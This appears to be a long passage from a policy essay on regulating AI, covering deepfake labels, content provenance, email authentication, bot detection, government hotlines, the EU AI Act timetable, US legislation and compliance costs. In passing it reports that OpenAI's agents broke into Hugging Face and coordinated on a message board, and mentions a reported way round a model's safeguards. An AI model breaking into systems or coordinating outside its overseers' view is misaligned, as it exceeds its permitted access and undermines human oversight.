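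The exemptions matter more for preventing war. Article 50 does not apply to people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons, even if they spread them on social media. Many of the people who share fakes during a crisis are ordinary nationalists who aren't doing it for an employer. An operation like the fake Israeli research institute that OpenAI exposed might also claim the exemption for reviewed text by naming an editor.

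Since September 2025, China has required all AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and hidden metadata. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, notes that China penalises people for removing labels and also for labelling human work as AI-generated. Platforms must check what users post and label AI-generated content themselves. California's AI Transparency Act requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to include hidden marks in their content and provide free detectors. Under a 2025 amendment, large platforms must also display these marks from January 2027 and may not knowingly remove them.

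### Signed records of origin

*Provenance* is a verifiable record of where content came from and how people changed it. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera or AI program calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and details such as the time and the tool used. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer fits the file.

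A valid signature shows which device or program made the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the scene was staged. If Russian soldiers filmed a staged capture with a camera that signs its files, the signature would still be valid.

Provenance may be more useful for defending genuine evidence than for exposing fakes. If the photograph of the graves at Minab had come with a signature from a known camera, it would have been harder to dismiss as AI-generated. Such signatures could help at the last step towards war. But a record of who filmed something, and where, can endanger that person. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people document human rights abuses on video, complained that the second draft of the EU code did not address privacy in its rules on signed metadata, and said that existing data-protection law was not enough.

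The record also has to reach the viewer, and it usually doesn't. In a test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post posted a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. None kept the video's Content Credentials, and only YouTube gave any sign that it was artificial. The news site Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop before uploading it could strip the metadata.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a March 2026 test of five platforms that had promised to label AI content. A reporter posted more than 200 AI images and videos to them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. An Indicator audit in October 2025 found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

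Incompatible standards explain some of the failures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, whereas LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. Both audits took place before Article 50 applied, so the results may have improved since. But Article 50 binds the companies that make and use AI systems, so a platform that only hosts someone else's deepfake has no duty under it to display the mark.

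### Whether labels change what people believe

Labels make people doubt fake images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-made and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34, the largest reduction in either experiment. The "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

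Labels on written arguments seem to have much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments for policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.7 points, and it made no significant difference whether readers believed the author was an AI or a human expert. This is compatible with the result for images. A photograph persuades people that something happened, so it loses its value as evidence if a machine invented it, while a good argument remains good whoever wrote it. Labels should therefore work better against a forged video of an attack than against a long campaign of persuasive essays.

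Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or a moral offence. A clear warning that the video was fake did not completely remove its influence on viewers.

Labelling some images also affects whether people believe the unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users six real images and six made or altered by AI. Two thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the AI images. The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 of a standard deviation, but raised belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. People apparently took the missing label as a sign that an image was real.

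This could make patchy labelling worse than none. If the effects were the same on Instagram, where 15 of Indicator's 105 fakes got a label, the labels would lower belief in those 15 by 15 × 0.27, or about 4 units in total. The absence of labels would raise belief in the other 90 by 90 × 0.054, or about 5 units. Overall, people would believe the fakes slightly more than if the platform had labelled nothing. The two effects cancel out when one fake in six is labelled. The calculation is rough, because people who seldom see a label may not draw any conclusion from its absence, but it suggests that legislators should care more about how many fakes get a label than about the icon's design.

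A government that issues general warnings about deepfakes may lead its citizens to disbelieve genuine footage as well. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake alone, while nearly half suspected more than one video.

### Deepfake laws in American courts

Some American states have gone beyond labels and banned certain deepfakes, and these laws have met strong free-speech objections. In July 2024 Musk shared a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. California responded with a ban on some deceptive deepfakes around elections, which allowed parodies only if they carried a prominent label. The label would have filled the screen on the Harris video. Christopher Kohls, who had made the video, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024,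 calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025.

Mendez also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A ban on false reports about a possible war would face similar objections. The US Constitution protects many false statements, partly because the government would otherwise decide which ones are false. In a fast-moving crisis, officials may not know which reports are false, and some may prefer the false version.

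Rules against faking a message's sender are easier to defend than rules against false content. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, and did not have to decide whether anything the voice said was true.

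### Email and stolen accounts

Musk worried in particular about "spoofed email accounts", a problem with a fairly good technical solution. Email originally had no check on the sender's address, so anyone could put a defence ministry's address at the top of a message. The ministry can now publish three records alongside its internet address. One lists the computers that may send its email. Another contains a public key for checking a signature on each message. The third, called DMARC, specifies whether the receiving computer should deliver, treat as spam or reject a message in the ministry's name that fails both checks.

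In October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security gave US civilian agencies a year to adopt the strictest setting of DMARC, a standard for checking that an email comes from the domain it claims. Google and Yahoo have required DMARC records from bulk senders since February 2024. These rules make it harder for a fake email to look authentic, and they take effect before anyone reads the message. They don't restrict free speech, since nobody has a right to impersonate a government agency.

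Email authentication standards such as DMARC work only if organisations choose a strict setting. American agencies warned in May 2024 that North Korean hackers were posing as journalists and academics by using the addresses of organisations that had instructed receiving computers to deliver messages even if they failed the check. DMARC also does not protect against a similar-looking address or a stolen genuine account, like the Associated Press's in 2013.

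The best protection against theft is probably the passkey, which Schroeder and colleagues want governments to promote. A passkey is a secret that stays on the user's device and works only with the genuine website, so a user cannot mistakenly type it into a fake page. A government could require passkeys for the accounts of ministries, armed forces and news agencies without regulating what anybody says.

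### Bots that say what they are

Article 50 also requires suppliers to design chatbots and agents so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose at every new interaction that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A Californian law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot that hides its artificial nature to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. The law would not cover a bot that called for war when no election was near.

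Operators of a secret swarm would ignore such rules, but the rules give a platform or an authority a simple reason to remove the accounts it catches, because posing as a person is forbidden whether the posts are true or false. The rules also allow honest uses. Schroeder and colleagues point out that an AI that discloses itself could help people who lack time or do not write the language well to take part in politics.

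### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A stricter rule would make users prove that they are human. An organisation could check each person once, by examining a passport or meeting them, and issue a digital credential. Cryptography could let the holder prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing who they are. The website could also recognise a second account opened with the same credential. Anyone running 10,000 fake accounts would then need credentials from 10,000 real people, which would make it much harder to fake a majority.

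Proof of humanity would not make this impossible, since people can sell or rent out their credentials, and hackers can take over verified accounts. Schroeder and colleagues accept that it is "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, and checking faces or irises instead of documents creates privacy risks.

The most serious objection is the loss of anonymity. Dissidents and whistleblowers often depend on it, and some of them are the people most likely to reveal that a government is lying about a war. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular South Korean sites. The country's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012. China still requires people to register online accounts under their real identities, which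 makes it easier for officials to find critics.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people post anonymously after verification, repeating the check periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and charging a symbolic fee that would add up for anyone running thousands of bots. These safeguards are sensible, but users would have to trust that nobody kept a list linking names to accounts. A democracy could probably build such a system, though people whose government wanted that list would be unwise to rely on it.

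### Searching for coordinated accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess how their services could harm elections, public debate or public security, including through fake accounts and automated manipulation, and then reduce those risks. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling the blue tick that users had understood as a sign of a verified identity.

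Investigators look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when most accounts are genuine. If AI runs 1% of a platform's one million accounts, a detector that catches 95% of the AI accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the people will flag 9,500 AI accounts and 9,900 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
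| **10,000 AI-run accounts** | 9,500 | 500 |
| **990,000 people** | 9,900 | 980,100 |

The platform has flagged 19,400 accounts, and about half of them belong to people. If AI ran only 0.1% of the accounts, the same detector would flag 950 AI accounts and 9,990 human ones, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. The error rate may also rise in a war scare, when many people suddenly post about the same thing in similar words.

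A platform that banned every flagged account would therefore silence thousands of citizens when public debate matters most. It could instead slow the spread of posts from the 19,400 flagged accounts and ask only those accounts for proof of personhood. The other 980,600 would keep their anonymity, and anyone wrongly flagged could quickly show that they are a real person.

Platforms may not search very hard for fake accounts without a legal duty. These accounts add to the activity that platforms sell to advertisers, and users cannot easily tell which platforms have the most bots. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for coordinated behaviour, with public audits of how well the searches work. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers would test the detectors against artificial swarms on simulated networks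 before a real attack.

They also propose making manipulation less profitable. Platforms would share no advertising revenue with swarms, and would publish audited figures on bot traffic. App stores and advertising markets could drop a platform that refused to cooperate. That last measure might be very effective, but a government that controlled it could also use it to shut down a platform for carrying criticism.

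### When governments decide what is false

Some governments already use laws against false information in this way. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. A Moscow councillor, Alexei Gorinov, received seven years that July for condemning the war at a council meeting. Later in 2022, Turkey introduced prison terms of up to three years for spreading false information about security or public order.

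Laws like these can make war more likely. The Russian public needs accurate reports to challenge its government's claims, but the law treats some of those reports as crimes. The law would then prevent correction at the sixth step, even though it looked like a defence at the second.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that authorities should judge accounts by how they behave, not by whether their posts are true. A thousand accounts under one person's control are deceptive even if every post is accurate. This avoids the worst problem, which is officials deciding what is true, though they could still accuse a real protest movement of being a swarm of fake accounts. If a government used AI agents to answer propaganda, Schroeder and colleagues would require independent oversight, published criteria for what counts as manipulation, and a clear label on everything the agents posted. They call the use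 of such agents perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could also use them to drown out dissent.

A proposed AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil-society groups and international institutions, would do much of the investigation. Its members would collect evidence in a standard form, protect users' privacy and publish verified reports of incidents. The observatory would impose no penalties, but regulators could act on its reports, and an impartial international body could investigate serious cases that crossed borders. This would make it harder for one government to invent a foreign swarm as a pretext. But a careful investigation takes time, and leaders facing a forged attack may have only minutes to respond.

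### Direct lines between governments

The fastest correction usually comes from the government accused in the forgery. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to deliver and decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It has always carried text, because leaders might mishear each other or answer too quickly on the telephone. In June 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet Union might have misread a real and alarming movement of aircraft.

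India and Pakistan have a phone line between their senior military commanders. On 10 May 2025, while AI fakes and false reports of victories were still spreading, Pakistan's commander called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon, without first having to persuade millions of social media users.

A hotline is useful only if people use it. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, and Pakistan complained that nobody had called to explain. China refused a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

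Leaders also have to be sure who is calling. In November 2008, during the attacks on Mumbai, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. In 2025 someone used an AI copy of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to officials, including three foreign ministers. A permanent encrypted line that both sides test regularly protects against impersonation much better than recognising a voice does. Officials could also agree to call back on that line before acting on any threat that arrives another way.

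People other than presidents need such lines too. If the missile crew in Musk's example had a working line to civilian air traffic control, and orders to use it before firing whenever there was time, the airliner might be saved even if the AI had hacked its route and written a perfectly convincing lie.

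## Checking whether regulation can arrive in time

A government could design good rules for AI and still introduce them too late. Technology changes faster than legislatures and courts do, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes the resulting choice as "reckless action", taken without enough facts, or "paralysis".

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, identified a more awkward problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, companies and their customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. A faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem, but it would still know too little at the start.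 Governor Ducey's objection to Musk concerned the early stage of this Collingridge dilemma, while Musk's story of companies resisting rules for years concerned the late stage.

Lawmakers have regulated technology both too early and too late. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions early laws on online activity as examples of overreach. One such law is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986, before the web existed, to punish hackers. Its ban on exceeding "authorized access" was so vague that prosecutors later used it against people who had merely broken a website's terms of use. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) describes the opposite problem with social media. It summarises the journalist Casey Newton's argument that Congress debated the subject after 2016 but never passed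 meaningful rules, so judges and juries have done most of the regulating.

### What slowness implies

Musk complained to the governors that regulation "takes forever", and concluded that it had to start early. The same complaint could equally support not relying on new laws at all. *Law Proofing the Future* favours broadly worded statutes and the general principles that judges apply, because these adapt to new technology better than detailed rules do. A duty to take reasonable care, for example, already covers a chatbot. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses building respect for the law into AI systems themselves. This would work faster than any court, though developers would have to update the systems and their tests whenever the law changed.

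Whether regulation can arrive in time depends on how long a law takes and how soon the danger comes. The EU took five years and three months to go from proposing its AI law to having an office that could enforce the rules on the most capable models. At that pace, a similar law proposed in January 2027 could be enforced from April 2032. That would be early enough if Ege Erdil is right that AI will probably not automate all work before about 2040. It would be more than three years too late if AI surpasses every human expert before 2029, which Daniel Kokotajlo thinks more likely than not.

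Because new laws take a long time to make, a government has reason to start now even if forecasts put the serious risks from AI many years away. If forecasts put them sooner, it has reason to look for powers it already has or could get through legislation within months. A government unsure which forecast to believe has some reason to do both.

### The EU's timetable

| Date | Step in the EU | AI at the time |
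|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | ChatGPT is still 19 months away |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Meta has just published Llama 3.1 |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | OpenAI has just released its first browsing agent |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the month before |
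| December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply | |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products will apply | |

Legislators spent 39 of the 63 months before August 2026 agreeing on the text. They chose to give companies and officials the other 24 as a grace period, so a good part of the delay was avoidable.

The slowness also did some good. The Commission's original proposal put no specific duties on general-purpose models, because it dealt with particular uses of AI. Parliament and the member states added those duties after ChatGPT appeared. If the EU had finished in a year, its AI law would have barely covered the systems that worry people most.

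The last two dates in the table were originally earlier. In November 2025 the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and it became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It gave developers of systems for high-risk uses another 16 months, and makers of products that contain high-risk AI another 12. The EU had started early, but according to the regulation's preamble, it needed the extra time because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities meant to apply the rules.

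The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had counted on a delay were right and may well count on another in 2027. People who wanted the Act sooner are unhappy with the changes, and so is Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who thinks the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time.

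The same regulation shows that the EU can act quickly when it wants to. Legislators used it to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission lists the ban as taking effect in December 2026, about a year after it proposed the Omnibus. But the Omnibus was already on its way through Parliament, and few politicians would defend the banned systems.

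### How far AI could move in 16 months

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, offer one measure of the pace of AI to compare with the delay in regulation. They gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks of the kind AI companies work on. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months.

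At one doubling every 3 months, a 16-month delay allows about 5.3 doublings, or a roughly 40-fold increase. If the trend continued, the leading model of December 2027 would get as far on these tasks as the leading model of August 2026 with about a fortieth of the computing.

That figure is extremely uncertain. The margin of error on the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the increase could be anywhere from about 680-fold down to about 9-fold. Jaffe and Sherburn had only ten months of data on the faster trend. When they measured progress by the models' final scores instead, performance doubled every 14.6 months, which would mean only slightly more than a twofold increase during the delay.

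Other measurements are also more modest. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot.

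Even if the fortyfold figure were reliable, it would not mean that AI becomes forty times as dangerous, since choosing good experiments is a different skill from hacking or deceiving people. Nor would it prove that the postponement was a mistake. The postponed duties mostly concern software such as programs that sort job applications, and the need to check such software does not double every three months. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on the most capable models, and those duties matter far more to Musk's case.

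The comparison is more useful for deciding how to word a law. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense after five doublings as before, but a list of dangerous abilities or a computing-power threshold may be out of date before anyone has enforced it.

### Congress since 2017

Congress had a chance to follow a mild version of Musk's advice within five months of his speech. In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI, similar to the fact-finding Musk had described to Ducey. It never became law. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published an outline for licensing the most advanced models, and Congress did not enact that either.

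Presidents have moved faster, but their successors can undo their orders. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Congress has passed narrow rules, such as a 2025 law that requires platforms to take down intimate deepfakes. But a bill against deceptive AI recordings of candidates for federal office had not moved past its introduction by June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

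Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a general law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they published on 4 June 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed parts of it. On 23 July the two introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the House sent it to two committees that day. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

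### The dispute over state laws

Much of the delay in Washington comes from an argument about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. States have moved faster than Congress. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and it took effect a year later, though it passed partly because its requirements are light.

The White House wants one national standard. Its March 2026 framework says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update. The point is reasonable, since a model trained in Texas is for sale in New York the same day. But Congress has often been asked to remove state rules before agreeing on any federal ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium that the lawyer Charlie Bullock said would have replaced most state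 AI laws "with essentially nothing". Republicans left another attempt to block state AI laws out of the annual defence bill that December, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported.

The June draft did offer something in exchange, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework so far. He opposed it as written because it would cancel too many state laws. It pre-empted any law "specifically regulating" the development of a model, and he thought a court would probably apply that phrase to more than the few state laws on catastrophic risk. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), it stops states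 from adding duties in those three areas but leaves them free to regulate how people use AI.

Pre-emption matters to the pacing problem because, if Congress passes a weak law and then does nothing for ten years, the states cannot fill the gap. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the June draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one.

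### After the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, which improved the odds of regulation arriving in time. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that Trump will face an opposition Congress for his last two years. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Congress would then be creating something like the regulator Musk asked for almost ten years earlier.

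Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto any bill. Hashim wrote on the morning after the vote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 members of the House. Even then, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, but admits that nothing is certain with Trump. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also think a federal standard is possible, though they do not expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear.

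Polls suggest that the public would welcome rules on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a survey that AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people can tell a pollster they support rules without giving anything up. Newsroom America reports that voters approved limits on data centres in at least 38 places, though many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests.

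The result slightly weakens the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, because AI companies, though rich and well connected, are not yet so entrenched that voters cannot hurt them. Newton observed that the industry's political funds got almost nothing for their money, and nor did Musk get much for the nearly half a billion dollars he had spent on the elections.

### An order that took one afternoon

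Governments can also act very quickly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US government to cut off every foreign national from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, which it did. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed the government had heard of a way round Fable's safeguards, and said that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that by 30 June the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

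No new law was necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control statute, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used this power to keep chips from China, but never so broadly.

The pacing problem is therefore not inevitable, since a government with an old, broad statute and a worried minister can stop a product within hours. But the order was secret, and the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already quarrelling, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented a disaster or punished a critic. Anthropic has an interest in having its version believed, though it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and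 open process. Bullock complains that officials seemed surprised and had to improvise with powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind".

### Rules that can change

Collingridge thought people could ease his dilemma by making decisions they could correct as they learned more. Legislators can make laws easier to correct in several ways, but each reduces legal certainty or accountability to voters.

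**Delegated thresholds.** A legislature can set a threshold and let officials change it. The European Commission can adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk unless Parliament or the member states object. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. This could become a serious gap if better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year. In three years, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. A power to adjust thresholds in both directions would fix this, but it would leave the decision to an unelected official, and a company planning a two-year project would not know which rules would apply when it finished.

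Experts can revise a code of practice much faster than a parliament can amend a statute, though the EU's code for general-purpose models came out about ten weeks after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. But such codes have "limited legal effect", according to the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, and do not create a presumption that a company complies. A developer can use the code to make its case to the AI Office and still fail to persuade it. Voters also have little say over what a group of experts and companies put in the code.

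A law could impose extra duties once a model passes a certain capability test, however much computing went into it. This would address the problem that computing is a poor guide to danger, but test results are imprecise. Suppose the law applied to any model at least twice as efficient as human experts at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn's best estimate for Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times, which is above that threshold, but their margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the developer's lawyers would cite the lower figure. Someone has to settle such disputes, and the FRONTIER Act would give much of the assessment to private auditors licensed by the government but hired by the developers. Bullock warns that under Illinois's law, where companies also pay their auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them, auditors will compete to be the least demanding. Federal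 licensing would help, provided the government actually withdrew licences.

The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to give reasons, state what the company must do to get the order lifted, and defend it at a hearing if the company asked for one. A federal court could then review the order. This process would be about as fast as the Fable order and much more accountable. Because the power covers internal use, it could also have stopped a test like OpenAI's. The drawback is that one political appointee could shut down a company's main product on a preliminary judgement, and 45 days is a long time in this industry, even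 if the company eventually wins.

Musk told the governors that regulations are immortal. The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which ends a rule unless legislators renew it. But legislatures easily fail to act, so a good law can expire as well as a bad one. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies warn each other about attacks without breaking antitrust law. Roll Call reported that the act's long-term renewal had stalled, partly because some politicians objected to a related agency. If the ban on state laws lapses, the public keeps some protection because the states get their powers back, but it may have none if the safety duties lapse. Requiring a review while the duties stay in force would be safer, although legislators can ignore a review too.

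**A standing expert agency.** All the other devices depend on officials who understand the technology. Bullock argues that Congress should create that expertise now, because the federal government may need it suddenly and cannot build it in a few months. The June draft would have given the government's existing AI testing centre $100 million a year and power to write rules. A standing agency is the part of Musk's proposal that suffers least from Collingridge's dilemma, since it can learn about the technology before it knows what to forbid. But it can grow too close to the companies it watches, especially when its staff would mainly look to them for their next jobs. American courts have become less willing to let agencies read broad powers into vague statutes, so a company might follow a rule for years before a judge struck it down. Bullock would prefer Congress to spell out the enforcement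 powers.

Regulators' usual weakness is a lack of money and staff. Regulation 2026/1744 urges the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent experts, but leaves the amount of funding to the ordinary budget. Without those experts, a power to act quickly may go unused. An emergency order could have stopped OpenAI's agents early only if some official had known about their message board.

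## Weighing the cost of regulation

Rules that arrive in time may still have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Critics of AI regulation may have any of five drawbacks in mind: the expense of complying, the benefits lost during delays, the advantage that large firms gain over small ones, the departure of companies, and the ground a country loses to its rivals. A rule can have a minor drawback of one kind and a severe one of another. A pause in development, for example, requires little paperwork but delays all the benefits that further development would bring.

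### Compliance

When the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated what compliance would cost. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives figures for a single high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications. Meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Users would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year, mainly for human oversight. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4-5% of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding another 2-5%.

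These figures cover checks on data, documentation and information for users. They exclude the work of making a system accurate, which the Commission assumed companies would do anyway. They also exclude a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. CEPS led the supporting study, and its *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) estimates that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Commission staff said that most AI companies already had such a system and that counting it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

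The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the total far higher, at €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS replied that the centre had probably applied the study's figure of 17% to all AI investment. That figure, used in the headline of DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, was for companies that did none of the required work already. CEPS also assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which alone would cut the €10.9 billion to about €1.1 billion. But the Commission's figure may be too low, because it excluded some costs that the study had counted, as Haataja and Bryson (2021) point out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*

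Industry estimates of the cost are still high. The Parliament Magazine's opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, mostly for certification. Nobody can know the actual cost yet, because most of the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

The savings from weakening the rules are equally uncertain. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised businesses savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from a package of changes to digital law. The Commission estimated that the AI changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. At least half of that came from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, which it had priced at €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. Most of the rest came from not making companies comply before technical standards were ready, and the Commission based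 its estimate of the extra cost of complying early on a survey with 44 responses. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the package's estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided". None of the AI savings came from relaxing the duties on the most capable models, which matter most to Musk's case.

For those models, the best estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which put the cost of the toughest rules then under negotiation at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that was about €1.4 million out of €2 billion, enough to pay for five extra staff for about five months, outside evaluators and documentation. The Future Society favours strict rules, and its investment figure includes chips that a developer can reuse, which lowers the percentages.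 But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be below 1% of the investment for the largest models.

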